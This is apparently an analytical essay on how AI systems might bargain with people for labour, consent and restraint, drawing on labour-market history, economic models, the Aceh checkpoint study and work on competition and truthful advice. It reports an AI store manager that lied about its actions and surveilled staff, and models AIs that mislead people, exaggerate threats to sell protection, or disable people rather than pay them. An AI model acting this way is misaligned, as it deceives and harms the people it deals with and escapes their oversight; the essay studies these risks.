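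These laws punished the new employer, but the worker could still quit. In 1885 William Tarpley hired an Alabama farm laborer named Dan Ellington, who had left another employer more than four months before his contract ran out. Tarpley said he hadn't known about the contract, but the state's Supreme Court upheld the verdict against him. After that, it was risky to hire anyone who might still have a contract elsewhere. *The Law and Economics of Post-Civil War* (Bernstein, 1996) describes other laws that essentially banned recruiters from hiring Black workers for jobs in other states. The US Supreme Court upheld them in 1900.

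Naidu (2010), in *Recruitment Restrictions and Labor Markets*, measured the effect of the fines for enticement using the work histories of 172 Black farmers and farm workers in one Arkansas county. Many were sharecroppers, who farmed a landowner's fields under a yearly contract for a share of the crop. Doubling the maximum fine from $126 to $252 cut a sharecropper's chance of moving in a given year from 17% to 12%. Sharecroppers also became less likely to move up to renting or owning land.

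Farm wages across the South fell too, but only by 0.1% to 0.2% for a 10% higher fine. Naidu thinks this understates the effect, because the wage records cover day laborers, and the laws mainly restricted sharecroppers. He also found that Black farm workers who had lived under higher fines got smaller raises as they grew older, probably because they had received fewer offers of better jobs. The Arkansas fine changed only twice in the period he studied, so other changes at those times could explain part of the result there.

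The South had thousands of planters, but a law against outbidding each other for workers gave them some of the power of a single employer. People who deal with several AI systems would be in a similar position to those workers if a rule stopped the systems from making better offers to each other's human partners.

### How an AI employer would differ

Coal miners could go to another mine, and banana workers could pick coffee. For people facing a single AI system, the equivalent would be an economy that still runs without it. If people can get food, housing and work there, the AI has to offer them something better. If the AI controls most of the land, energy and factories, hardly anyone can refuse its offer. Then ε in the formula falls towards zero, and so does the share of their output that people get.

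If people couldn't leave, they would have to rely on acting together or on the law. A union of everyone who works for the AI could still enforce a minimum, as in the town with the $15 wage. But when leaving is hard, organizing can be hard too, as it was in Colombia. The law can also favor the employer, as it did when Southern legislatures passed the limits on recruiting that planters wanted. An AI system with influence over officials might get similar rules. But a government may be able to switch an AI system off, which is a stronger threat than most workers have ever had against an employer.

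An AI employer might also know much more about each worker. The formula assumes that everyone gets the same wage. In the example town, some of the 100 workers would have taken $2 or $5, and together they gain about $500 a day from being paid $10. If the employer knew the least that each person would accept, it could offer exactly that. It would hire all 200 workers instead of the 100 hired at a single wage, roughly double its profit, and leave the workers no better off than without the jobs. A mine owner couldn't find out so much about every miner, but an AI system that talks to each worker every day might come close.

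How much an employer invests in its workers also depends on how long it expects to need them. United Fruit built schools because it expected to need workers for decades. An AI system that expects to replace its workers in two or three years has little reason to pay for their children's education.

A few AI systems already hire people, though on a tiny scale. The company Andon Labs has set up a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, each run by an AI agent. Luna, the San Francisco agent, effectively acts as chief executive and chooses the products and prices, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers. When the café needed a barista, its agent advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed people by phone and made offers without human help.

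Both agents make odd mistakes. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, recounts that Mona, the agent in Stockholm, ordered 120 eggs for a café that has no stove. The baristas set up a shelf, the "Hall of Shame", to display Mona's strangest purchases. Luna's record is more worrying. *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, reports that Luna lied about what it had done in the store, surveilled its staff and mistakenly tried to hire someone in Afghanistan.

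These two small businesses, both run by one company, show that AI systems can do the work of hiring. They provide very little evidence about the terms AI systems would set if they were free to choose. Luna's two workers are legally employees of Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. They also live in a large city, where they can look for another job if they don't like working for an AI.

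## When human cooperation is no longer scarce

Coal companies and banana growers always needed workers, but an AI system may need people less every year. Mohseni models how competition for people's cooperation changes as that need disappears.

### How far rivals can raise the price

The model divides one unit of resources between people and an AI system. The AI turns each unit it holds into an amount κ of whatever it wants, so κ measures its capability. It produces this much only if people get enough to maintain the labor, institutions and infrastructure it relies on. Otherwise it produces a fraction θ as much. This fraction measures the AI's independence. It is 0 if the AI can do nothing without people and 1 if it doesn't need them.

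If people get a share x, the AI produces κ × (1 − x). If it keeps everything and works without their cooperation, it produces κ × θ. An AI that doesn't care about people will refuse any deal in which 1 − x is smaller than θ, so the largest share it would give up is 1 − θ.

Greater capability alone does not change the share an AI would give up for people's help, because an AI that is ten times as capable produces ten times as much both with that help and without it. People lose this kind of leverage when AI systems learn to do without them. Mohseni assumes this will happen as capability grows but does not prove it.

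Suppose two equal AIs want to work with people, who can work with only one of them. The winner produces κ × (1 − x) and the loser produces κ × θ. As long as the winner produces more, the loser can gain by offering people a little more, so the bidding continues until 1 − x falls to θ. In the earlier example, where each AI produces 60 alone and 100 with human cooperation, θ is 0.6 and the bidding stops at an offer of 40. Adding more equal bidders would not change that offer.

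A single AI gives people their fallback of 10 plus half of the difference between 10 and its limit.

| Independence θ | Most an AI would pay | People get from one AI | People get from two equal AIs | Gain from the second AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40 | 25 | 40 | 15 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 15 | 20 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

At 0.9, the most the AI would offer equals what people would have without a deal, so there is nothing left to bargain over. Above 0.9, no AI would offer them enough to make a deal worthwhile.

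The example simplifies the model by treating every unit as equally valuable to people. Mohseni uses 1 − e^(−sx) for the human payoff, where s is how productive resources are in human hands, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. If s is 3 and nothing else changes, people get about 23 units from a single AI with a θ of 0.6, instead of 25. With two AIs bidding, people still get 40, because the bidding depends only on what the AIs stand to gain.

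The formula also gives the share of resources people need to be as well off as before AI, when they had all the resources but s was only 1. If s is now 3, they need a third, or about 33 of the 100. So at a θ of 0.6, people who face one AI are worse off than before AI and people who face two are better off, while at 0.8 they are worse off either way. If AI made people ten times as productive with the resources they have, they would need only a tenth, and competition could keep them above the old standard until θ reached 0.9.

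A second AI therefore matters most while the AIs still depend on people a good deal. Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameter values. In 62.3% of them, some split would have left both sides better off than they would be apart, but bargaining with a selfish AI produced such a split in only 36.8%. The difference comes from the AI's bargaining power, which can let it keep most of the gains. Equal rivals would remove that power, so they could help people in about a quarter of the combinations. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges Mohseni chose and aren't probabilities.

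### When people undercut each other

So far, we have treated humanity as a single seller. Suppose instead that two identical groups of people could each supply what an AI needs, and that each would have 10 without a deal. If the first group asks for 25, the second can ask for 24 and get the deal. The first then asks for 23, and so on down to 10. The price falls this way even if θ is 0 and the AI would pay up to 100. If the second group had 14 without a deal, the first could get up to 14, because the second would not accept less than that.

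Adding AIs increases people's bargaining power only if the AIs outnumber the groups of people they can hire. If three AIs each need one group and there are only two groups, an AI that would otherwise get nobody bids the price up to the most it is willing to pay. If there are two AIs and three groups, the group left over offers to work for less. Most workers are probably closer to the second case.

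People can avoid this by selling jointly, as a union does, or by controlling an input the AI can't get elsewhere. Mohseni gives the example of chips and data centers. But the benefits go to whoever controls such an input. In one of his calculations, 5% of the population controls an input the AI depends on. This group stays better off than before AI until θ reaches 0.92, even if the AI puts no weight on human welfare. For everyone else to stay better off, the AI has to put a weight of 0.81 (out of 1) on human welfare when θ is 0.5, and 0.96 when θ is 0.9.

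That gap depends on Mohseni's assumption that the other 95% have less bargaining power and more to lose in a conflict. If they matched the 5% in both respects, they would not need the AI's goodwill at θ = 0.5.

### Wages when machines can do everything

Economists who study full automation usually assume that many firms compete for every worker. That is about as much competition as workers could hope for, so these models are a good test of what competition achieves for them once machines can do all human work.

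Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide work into tiny tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task humans can.) As technology improves, machines can do tasks further up the ranking. At first this raises wages, because people can concentrate on the tasks that machines can't do, and those tasks become more valuable as machines produce more of everything else. Eventually there are too many people for the remaining tasks, so some have to compete with machines directly. A worker then earns no more than it would cost to have a machine do the same work.

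In Korinek and Suh's model, with equal amounts of capital and labor, human labor stops being scarce when machines can do half of all tasks. If wages start at 1, they rise to about 1.46 when machines can do 30% of tasks and are back at 1 when machines can do 50%, although output has doubled by then. In another example, there is ten times as much capital as labor and tasks depend more strongly on each other. Wages rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then fall by about 85% before machines can do 91%. Wages can therefore collapse while some tasks still require people.

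Saving and investment can delay the fall in wages, since more capital makes labor relatively scarce again. If the supply of very complex tasks is large enough, wages may rise forever. But if machines can do everything, wages fall to the return on machines, no matter how much people have saved. Fixed resources such as minerals worsen the outlook for wages. Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation could bring workers large gains, but would mean giving up a growing share of output.

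Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a milder conclusion. In his model, people keep a positive wage because computing power ("compute") is limited and a person who does a job frees some of it for other uses. If replacing a worker for an hour would take compute that could produce $30 of goods elsewhere, the worker's hour is worth $30. But compute keeps growing and the number of people doesn't, so labor's share of total income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates of up to 10^18 operations per second for one human brain, or roughly 10^28 for everyone alive. The economy's computers might eventually reach 10^54 operations per second.

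Restrepo also proves that workers as a group would earn more than they did before AGI. Otherwise some of them could set up a zone without AGI, produce things the old way and earn their old wages. This outside option sets a minimum for what the rest of the economy has to pay. The argument fails if production also needs other limited resources, such as land and energy, because the zone would have to compete for them with an economy full of AI. Restrepo thinks the damage would be limited, partly because AGI would help to expand the supply of land and energy.

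The two models disagree less than they seem to. Restrepo's economy before AGI has no computers, and in Korinek and Suh's model, wages after full automation are the same as they would be with no automation. Machines have already made today's economy much more productive, so wages could fall a long way and still be higher than in a world without computers.

Both models also assume that people own the machines, so people's income from capital rises even as their wages fall. If AI systems owned themselves and kept what they produced, people would have to live on their wages and whatever else they owned.

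### The argument from comparative advantage

Noah Smith (2024) makes a more optimistic case for well-paid human work in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. He gives the example of a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but hires the secretary anyway, because his own time is worth more spent on deals. The secretary has a comparative advantage in typing, meaning that he gives up less by doing it than his boss would. Even a person who is worse than AI at everything has a comparative advantage in something.

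Smith applies this to AI with a second example. In an hour, a certain amount of compute can do $1,000 worth of work as a doctor or $2,000 worth as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor can do $200 worth. Using the compute for medicine would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering work to get $1,000 of medical work, so the human keeps the job even though the compute could do five times as much.

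One premise of the argument is that there will always be something more valuable for the AI to do. Many of the technologists Smith talks to reply that compute will become so cheap that this won't matter. Smith answers that cheaper AI makes society richer, and a richer society finds more valuable uses for AI, so taking it away from its best use means giving up more and more.

That would protect the doctor's job, but not necessarily her pay. According to *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, comparative advantage does not determine wages, the number of jobs or who receives the gains. Smith's figures imply a ceiling on the doctor's pay. If patients paid $400 for an hour with her, the AI's appointments would be worth $2,000, and it would be profitable to move compute from engineering to medicine. She can earn more than $400 only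 if the value of engineering also rises.

So her pay can keep growing only if each unit of compute becomes more valuable. In Restrepo's basic model, the economy grows because the amount of compute keeps growing, but the price of a unit settles at a fixed level, and so wages do too. When he adds AI systems that do scientific research, each unit becomes more productive over time and wages keep rising, though more slowly than output. This is closer to what Smith expects.

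Smith's other premise is that people can still afford to live. He raises the main objection himself, using horses as an example. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but once there were cars, the city land and human care that horses needed became more profitable to use for other purposes. Similarly, people would have to compete with AI for energy. Suppose a worker earns $200 a day and needs $50 for food, heating and electricity. If data centers bid up energy prices until the same things cost $500, she can't live on her wage, even though she still has a comparative advantage and a job.

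Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, extends this objection. An AI that collected all of the sun's light would give up only about 0.000000045% of it by leaving Earth's share alone. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion would be $77.18, and Arnault doesn't send people $77.18 because he can easily afford it. People would have to offer the AI something worth more to it than the sunlight, and comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that they could. Yudkowsky cites Europeans' treatment of Native Americans, whose labor wasn't necessarily worth more to Europeans than the land they lived on.

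The objection is strongest if AI can replace people in every respect while using fewer physical resources. One commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, argues that it would then make sense to use the resources that keep a human alive to produce more AI labor. Another replies that perfect replacement is "a very big if", since being better at a narrowly defined job isn't enough.

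Smith thinks chip factories are more likely than energy to limit the amount of AI, because their cost has been doubling about every four years. He also expects governments to step in before people starve. But when he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he added that the real economic danger of AI is that it could take too much land and energy, and he called for legal limits on data centers' use of both.

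Competition among AI systems could make this danger worse. Several AIs that bid against each other for people's work would probably do the same for electricity. A single AI that bought most of the electricity would have a reason to buy less of it to keep the price down, just as the only employer in a town hires fewer workers to keep wages down. That would hurt people who own power plants but help people who only pay electricity bills. More AIs may therefore raise both pay and electricity bills, and people who can't work would face the higher bills without the higher pay.

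### What AI systems can't make for themselves

Some kinds of cooperation are valuable because they come from people. Korinek and Suh call work that society reserves for humans "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers. In their model, enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even after machines could do everything. Restrepo is less hopeful, and expects pay to stop rising for work that people would value but the economy could grow without, including judicial work, hospitality and the arts. He also doubts that people would insist on a human therapist if a far more capable AI were always available.

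Legal consent seems harder to replace. A judge's ruling or a landowner's signature counts because the law says so, so an AI can't replace the judge just by writing better rulings. Consent is also harder to undercut than ordinary labor, since only one parliament can change a country's laws. But an AI that needs legal recognition in just one country could let governments compete to offer it, as companies do when they choose where to register. The governments would then be like the two groups that bid each other down to 10.

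How long an AI needs human consent depends on who enforces the law. Mohseni points out that if laws still protect people after they have lost their leverage, something must be enforcing those laws. It could be another AI, which would have to care about people, or a constraint built into the AI itself, which he counts as a form of alignment. Legitimacy has the same weakness, because an AI benefits from it only while people whose obedience it needs would otherwise refuse to obey.

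People's ability to resist an AI doesn't depend on being useful to it. Mohseni's model includes γ, the fraction of an AI's full output that people could destroy if talks failed, which raises the most the AI would give up from 1 − θ to 1 − θ + γ. If people could destroy 15 units of output in the example, the AI would have only 45 without a deal and would give up as much as 55 to get one. People would keep some leverage even at a θ of 1. But γ shrinks if the AI's output grows faster than the damage people can do, since 15 units are 15% of 100 but only 1.5% of 1,000. A deal made under this threat also gives the AI a reason to want people gone, because it would be better off without them.

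### Paying to keep people away from a rival

Mohseni's limit assumes that an AI that loses the bidding is no worse off than before. That may be wrong if the AIs compete for the same customers, land or political influence. Suppose the winner uses people's help to take business from the loser, whose output falls from 60 to 40. Each AI will then bid up to 60 of the 100 it could produce with people's help, because losing would leave it with only 40. People get 60 instead of 40, and both AIs end up with 40, less than the 60 each would have had if neither had made a deal with people.

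Competing AIs could keep bidding for people's cooperation even after people stop adding to output, if losing the bid harms the loser. At a θ of 0.9, an AI produces 100 with human cooperation and 90 without it, so two bidders would normally stop at 10. If losing would cut an AI's output from 90 to 70, they would bid up to 30, while a single AI would still pay 10. At a θ of 1, people add nothing to either AI's output, so the harm to the loser would have to come from something else people do for the winner, such as passing a law against its rival.

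Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996), in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, worked out a seller's best strategy when each buyer is harmed if another gets the item. If the harm is large enough compared with what the item is worth to its owner, the seller does best by selling to no one and collecting payments from the buyers anyway.

In the example, suppose that losing would cut an AI's output from 60 to 10. People could sell their cooperation to one AI for 90. Or they could ask each AI for 50 to stay neutral, and threaten to join the other if it refuses. An AI that pays is left with 10, the same as if it refused, so it has no reason to refuse. People collect 100 in total and keep their own 10. Under these assumptions, neutrality is the better deal whenever losing would cut an AI's output by more than 30. If the cut would be only 20, people do better by choosing a side.

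Kodritsch's (2011) lecture slides on this work, *Mechanism Design in the Presence of Externalities*, point out that the harm falls on a buyer whether or not it takes part, so an AI can't escape by staying out of the bidding. The slides also list assumptions that would be hard to meet in practice. The seller has to commit to a procedure in advance, and the buyers can't sign contracts that remove the harm. People would have to make a believable threat to join the other AI and then stay neutral after taking the money, which requires someone who can speak for all of them.

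The AIs could also cooperate with each other. In the 1994 working paper, Jehiel and colleagues found that the seller's best procedure is safe from groups of buyers acting together only if the buyers can't pay each other. Two AIs that expect to be left with 40 each would both gain by agreeing not to bid.

Without a binding procedure, talks could drag on. *Negative Externalities May Cause Delay in Negotiation* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1995) studies talks with a deadline in which a sale to one buyer harms the other buyers, and finds that in some cases a sale can happen only in the last few rounds. Delay would hurt people if the AIs needed them less each month.

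This kind of bidding also favors people who are hard to replace. Jehiel and Moldovanu (1996), in *Strategic Nonparticipation*, mention star baseball players and economics professors as examples of markets where losing to a competitor hurts. A team suffers when it loses a star to its main rival, but a farm that loses one laborer can hire another. An AI would gain little by paying one group of workers to stay away from its competitor if the competitor could hire the next group, so people would need to act together to make such payments worthwhile. And an AI that only wants to keep people from helping its competitor doesn't need them to work. It might pay them to do nothing, or it might find it cheaper to make them unable to help.

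## Needing any one AI, or needing all of them

An AI that could disable people as easily as pay them can sell its own restraint. If four AI systems are hiring, a worker needs a deal with only one and can take the best offer. But if each of the four could shut down a town's electricity, the town needs a deal with all of them, because any one left out could still cut the power. Economists call things substitutes when a buyer needs any one of them and complements when the buyer needs every one. The argument that a second bidder improves people's terms assumes that the AIs are substitutes, but when they are complements, each additional AI makes those terms worse.

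### Copper, zinc and brass

The French mathematician Cournot worked out both cases in *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth* (1838). For substitutes, he imagined two people who own identical springs and sell water in the same market. They charge less than a single owner would. For complements, he imagined that one monopolist sells all the copper and another sells all the zinc, and that both metals are useful only for making brass. Brass then costs more than it would if one company owned both metals.

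Suppose people want to open shops, and each of n AI systems can block any shop whose owner doesn't pay it. The shops' values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so if the AIs' prices add up to P, a fraction 1 − P of the shops open. Letting a shop open costs the AIs nothing, and each AI sets its price separately. If the other AIs charge R in total, an AI that charges p earns p × (1 − R − p), which is highest at p = (1 − R)/2. When all n AIs charge the same price, R = (n − 1) × p, so each charges 1/(n + 1) and together they charge n/(n + 1).

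The shopkeepers' surplus is what they gain beyond what they pay. A fraction 1 − P of them open shops and gain (1 − P)/2 on average after paying, so the surplus is (1 − P)²/2.

| AIs that can block a shop | Price each AI charges | Total price | Shops that open | Shopkeepers' surplus | AIs' total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 33% | 0.056 | 0.222 |
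| 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 20% | 0.020 | 0.160 |

If shopkeepers needed permission from only one AI, two AIs would undercut each other until the price fell to cost, which is zero, and the shopkeepers' surplus would be 0.5. Competition between Cournot's spring owners is weaker because they choose how much water to sell and let the market set the price. With the same demand and n owners, their price is 1/(n + 1), or 0.33 for two owners and 0.20 for four. Each AI in the table charges the same price, but a water buyer pays it once and a shopkeeper pays it to every AI.

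The AIs lose from this too. Two AIs that agreed to share a total price of 0.50 would charge 0.25 and earn 0.125 each. If one of them raised its price to 0.375, it would earn 0.141, because it would keep all the extra income while the other AI bore part of the loss from shops that no longer open. The other AI's income would fall to 0.094. When both set their prices separately, each charges 0.33 and earns 0.111. Setting prices together would therefore help both the AIs and the shopkeepers. Cournot remarked that the opposite happens when competing producers combine.

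The total price is higher when the AIs set their prices in turn than when they set them at the same time. If one of two AIs announces its price first, it charges 0.50 and the second adds 0.25, for a total of 0.75. With four AIs the total is about 0.94, and only 6% of the shops open. *Doubling Back on Double Marginalization* (2022) traces the modern theory of such chains back to Cournot and extends his proof to sellers who move one after another.

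The calculation assumes that the AIs don't know what each shop is worth. A single AI that knew a shop was worth 30 could charge the shopkeeper nearly 30, so needing a second AI couldn't leave the shopkeeper much worse off. But if both AIs insisted on 20 each, the shop wouldn't open.

### Bribes on the road to Medan

In *Corruption* (1993), Shleifer and Vishny applied the same reasoning to officials who take bribes. If one office controls every permit a shopkeeper needs, it sets the total bribe as a single monopolist would, at 0.50 in the example. If the shopkeeper needs permits from several offices that act separately, the bribes add up to 0.67 or 0.80. If several offices can issue the same permit, a shopkeeper asked for a bribe can go to another office, and the bribe falls towards zero. Shleifer and Vishny concluded that corruption is very high under weak governments that don't control their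 own agencies.

Olken and Barron (2009) tested this on Indonesian roads in *The Simple Economics of Extortion*. Their surveyors rode on 304 truck trips to and from the province of Aceh and recorded over 6,000 illegal payments, mostly to police and soldiers at checkpoints. A driver typically handed over 5,000 to 10,000 rupiah (about $0.55 to $1.10). An officer who got nothing might chase the truck, beat the driver or write a ticket that would make him lose days of work. Since a truck has to pass every checkpoint, the checkpoints are complements.

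After a 2005 peace agreement ended a 30-year civil war in Aceh, the government withdrew over 30,000 police and soldiers from the province. On the road from Meulaboh to Medan, the number of checkpoints inside Aceh fell from about 31 to between two and three. About 12 checkpoints remained in the neighboring province of North Sumatra, where the average bribe rose by 0.54% to 0.81% for every 1% fall in the number of checkpoints on the whole route.

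If one boss had set all the bribes, each 1% fall in the number of checkpoints should have raised the remaining bribes by 1%, keeping the total the same. If the officers had ignored the other checkpoints, bribes should not have changed. The estimates lie in between, as expected if each officer set his own price. Some are too imprecise to rule out 1%, so the evidence that the officers acted separately is weaker than the evidence that they responded to the number of checkpoints. If officers everywhere reacted as those in North Sumatra did, the driver's total checkpoint bribes fell by roughly 20% to 40%, although almost two thirds of the checkpoints had gone.

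Officers near the end of a journey also got more than those near the start. Suppose the cargo is worth 1 on delivery, and each officer gets half of what is still at stake because he can confiscate it. The last of two officers gets 0.5. The first knows that the driver will have to pay this later, so only 0.5 is at stake at his checkpoint, and he gets 0.25. The driver keeps 0.25, and with four officers he would keep about 0.06. People who negotiated with several AI systems one at a time would face the same problem. The last AI to sign could demand the most, because by then every other deal would depend on it.

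### Too many vetoes

Having to pay several gatekeepers can also leave a valuable resource unused. Heller (1998) argued that many Moscow storefronts stood empty after communism, while the kiosks on the street in front of them were full of goods, because too many owners had a right to keep others out of each storefront. He called this an anticommons, where people underuse a resource because many of them can exclude others. It is the opposite of a commons, such as a shared fishery, which people overuse because no one can exclude anyone.

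*Symmetric Tragedies* (Buchanan and Yoon, 2000) uses a formal model to show that the two problems are mirror images. Suppose several AIs pump water from a shared river, and the water is worth 1 − Q per unit to them when they take a total of Q. If n AIs each consider only themselves, each takes 1/(n + 1), so together they take 0.50 if there is one AI, 0.67 if there are two and 0.80 if there are four. The total they take follows the same formula as the total price they charge for permission in the shop example. In both cases, each AI ignores the losses its own decision causes the others.

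Heller's Moscow example is open to doubt. Sawers (2010), in *Reevaluating the Evidence for Anticommons in Transition Russia*, argues that kiosks were common because they needed less money than storefronts when credit was scarce, and because taxes, corruption and organized crime discouraged anything larger. That weakens the case that vetoes emptied the storefronts. Still, corruption and organized crime can also involve several people who each have to be paid.

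Buchanan and Yoon's model favors a single owner as the remedy, but *The Tragedy of the Anticommons in Knowledge* (2015) disputes both the model and that conclusion where the resource is knowledge. In the shop example, one AI gatekeeper is much better for people than four, but it still keeps half of the shops closed. Since opening a shop costs the AIs nothing, the best price for everyone taken together would be zero.

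### Which needs are of which kind

People can get work and advice from any one AI. Someone who turns down a job with one system can work for another, and a patient who distrusts one medical system can ask a second. But people need every AI to refrain from attacking them, defrauding them or pushing them off scarce land and water. In the earlier example, where each of three AIs has a 20% chance of cooperating, the chance that all three do is 0.8%, compared with 49% for at least one.

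When two offices can issue the same permit, competition gets rid of bribes because applicants can go to the other office. People can't get better terms for a particular AI's promise not to attack by turning to another AI, because no other AI can supply that promise.

Ordinary services can become complements too. If an AI doctor, an AI insurer and an AI pharmacy all have to approve a treatment, any one of them can block it just by doing its normal job. Having two competing systems at every step would solve this, as long as the patient could choose freely between them.

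Most people would need any one AI for some things and all of them for others. Suppose they buy advice, which any one AI can supply, and restraint, which they need from every AI, and that demand for each is the same as in the table. One AI leaves people with a surplus of 0.125 on each, or 0.25 in total. Two AIs leave them with 0.5 on advice and 0.056 on restraint, or 0.556 in total. With four AIs the total falls to 0.52, because the price of advice is already zero with two and the price of restraint keeps rising. So two AIs are better for people than either one or four.

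People do better with one AI than with two if the stakes in restraint are more than 5.4 times as large as those in advice. The threshold falls to 1.4 if the two AIs compete only as weakly as Cournot's spring owners. Protection from attack is probably worth far more to most people than cheap advice, which favors a single AI if attacks are a serious danger. If law and ordinary defenses already keep people safe from all of the AIs, people have little need to bargain for restraint, and the argument for competition is stronger.

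### Paying one AI for protection from the others

People might not need a deal with every AI if one of them could stop the rest. In the shop example with four AIs, suppose one learns to prevent the other three from blocking shops. It can then charge 0.50 instead of 0.20, and its income rises from 0.04 to 0.25. The shopkeepers pay this AI more, but their surplus rises from 0.020 to 0.125 because they no longer pay the others.

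A protector can charge more if it prevents more harm. Suppose the other AIs would take 30 units a year from a town, and the protector could stop them at a cost of 5. The town would pay up to 30 and the protector would need at least 5, so if they bargained equally well, they would settle on 17.5. A protector that could make a final offer would charge almost 30 and leave the town hardly better off. If it stopped only 80% of the harm, the most it could charge would be 24. Two equally good protectors would undercut each other down to 5, since the town needs only one. People could therefore gain from competition between protectors even when they would lose from having more possible attackers.

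A protector also earns more when the danger is greater. If the other AIs would take 60 instead of 30, the even split would rise from 17.5 to 32.5. So the protector has a reason to leave some attackers active, or to exaggerate what they could do. On the Aceh roads, the army and police charged trucks 300,000 to 600,000 rupiah (about $32 to $64) to travel in a convoy that supposedly protected them from rebels. The rebels were no longer active by the time the survey began. Per trip, drivers paid about as much in convoy fees as at all the checkpoints combined.

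Criminal organizations also sold protection on those roads. Most trucks paid one monthly, and firms that didn't pay risked having their trucks hijacked. Olken and Barron (2007), in an earlier version of *The Simple Economics of Extortion*, describe a second organization that sold time-stamped coupons to drivers leaving Medan for Banda Aceh. A coupon reduced the bribe at one of the weigh stations. So some protection did save drivers money, but they still paid bribes, and they paid the protector too.

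Protection can become more expensive as more people buy it, because the harm moves to those without it. Suppose raiding AIs take 100 units a year from 100 households, 1 from each. If half of the households buy protection and the raiders take the same total from the other half, each unprotected household loses 2 units. Those households would then be willing to pay twice as much for protection, although the total harm hasn't changed.

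A protector strong enough to stop every other AI could also attack the people it protects, and no other AI could sell them protection from it. They would again be bargaining with one AI, which could raise its fee once they depended on it. It would have some reason to keep them prosperous if it expected to collect the fee for many years, as the economist Mancur Olson argued about bandits who settle in one place instead of roving.

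## Whether rivalry makes AI systems tell humans the truth

An AI system that bargains with people has a reason to mislead them about what they would lose without a deal. For example, an AI selling a town protection from other AIs might exaggerate how much those AIs would take. An AI that hoped to sell the town something else would have a reason to prove the true figure. But if every AI that knew the figure also sold protection, probably none would correct the exaggeration.

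Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when rivalry between interested parties brings out the facts. The parties in their model provide verifiable information, so they can hide facts but can't invent them. A decision-maker who understands the situation well may not need rivals. If a protector could prove a high figure and doesn't, the town can assume the figure is low. Competition alone generally doesn't help a decision-maker who knows too little to reason this way, unless the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In other settings, people need both competition and skepticism.

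Gentzkow and Kamenica give one condition for full disclosure, which is that some party must want people to know the truth, whatever it is. Their *Competition in Persuasion* studies parties who choose what information to provide, and finds that the effect of competition is ambiguous in general. Milgrom and Roberts assume that parties cannot lie, which is not true of AI systems. However, Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari cite a 2002 result by Battaglini in which consulting several parties helps even when nobody can verify what they say.

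### A doctor advised by drug companies

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* applies this idea to conversations with AI models. A user has to choose an action, and the best choice depends on facts that the AIs know more about than she does. The game has four steps:

1. Each AI's developer fixes a conversation rule, which determines how its model will respond to anything the user might say. Training and releasing a model does this in practice.
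2. The user learns the rules and decides how to question the models.
3. A particular case comes up. The user sees some of the facts, the models see others, and they talk.
4. The user chooses the action that now looks best to her. Everyone's payoff depends on that action and on the facts.

The developers are in a Nash equilibrium if none of them could do better by changing only its own rule.

Suppose the user is a doctor choosing between two drugs, and each drug's maker has its own medical model. The right drug is worth 10 to a patient and the wrong one 5. Each company values the patient's outcome at the same amounts, but also gains 20 whenever the doctor prescribes its drug. Drug A is right for 60% of patients and drug B for the rest. Without advice the doctor can't tell which patients are which, so she gives everyone A. Patients get 8 on average, company A gets 28 and company B gets 8.

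If company B's model starts telling the doctor which drug suits each patient, patients get 10, company A gets 22 and company B gets 18. Company A would prefer the doctor to stay ignorant, but company B gets 10 more by informing her, so she will find out.

The same reasoning works however much each company gains from a sale, as long as both gain equally. The doctor always prescribes one of the two drugs, so the companies' average payoff is the patients' payoff plus 10. If honesty would make patients better off, it would raise this average, and at least one company would gain by switching to it. So if neither company would gain by switching, patients must already do as well as they would under honesty.

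The general condition is that some weighted mix of the AIs' goals comes close to the user's goals. Let u(a, y) be the user's payoff from action a when the facts are y, and let U₁ to Uₖ be the payoffs of the k AIs. There must be weights w₁ to wₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every a and y

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε.

In the doctor's case, both weights are ½, c is −10 and the error ε is zero. No single AI has to share the user's goals, and the user doesn't have to know the weights.

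The condition fails if a third drug exists and its maker has no model. Suppose the third drug is best for some patients, and each company expects to sell its own drug to half of them if the doctor never hears about the third. Telling her would cost a company 10 per patient in lost sales and gain it only 5 from patients' better health. Neither company has a reason to tell her, even though they are rivals.

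### Three versions of the guarantee

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* compares the user's payoff with what she would get from a single AI that fully shared her goals. If she consults all the models, and such an AI could have taught her exactly which action is best, then her payoff in every Nash equilibrium is within 2ε of what that AI would give her. Payoffs run from 0 to 1, so with an ε of 0.05 she loses at most 0.1. The proof relies on her acting the same way whichever model taught her the best action.

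Another version assumes a less calculating user, who reports her honest estimate of each action's value in every round and then chooses better-looking actions more often than worse ones, instead of always picking the best. An AI that shared her goals would only need to teach her roughly what each action is worth. Her information and the AI's must also be substitutes, meaning that knowing one makes the other less useful. Besides the 2ε, she loses some value through her imperfect choices and through errors in her estimates. The proven limit on those errors shrinks extremely slowly as the conversation gets longer. With two possible actions and a 10% allowance for conversations that end without agreement, bringing the main error term down to 0.1 takes about 60 trillion rounds. Real conversations may do much better than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

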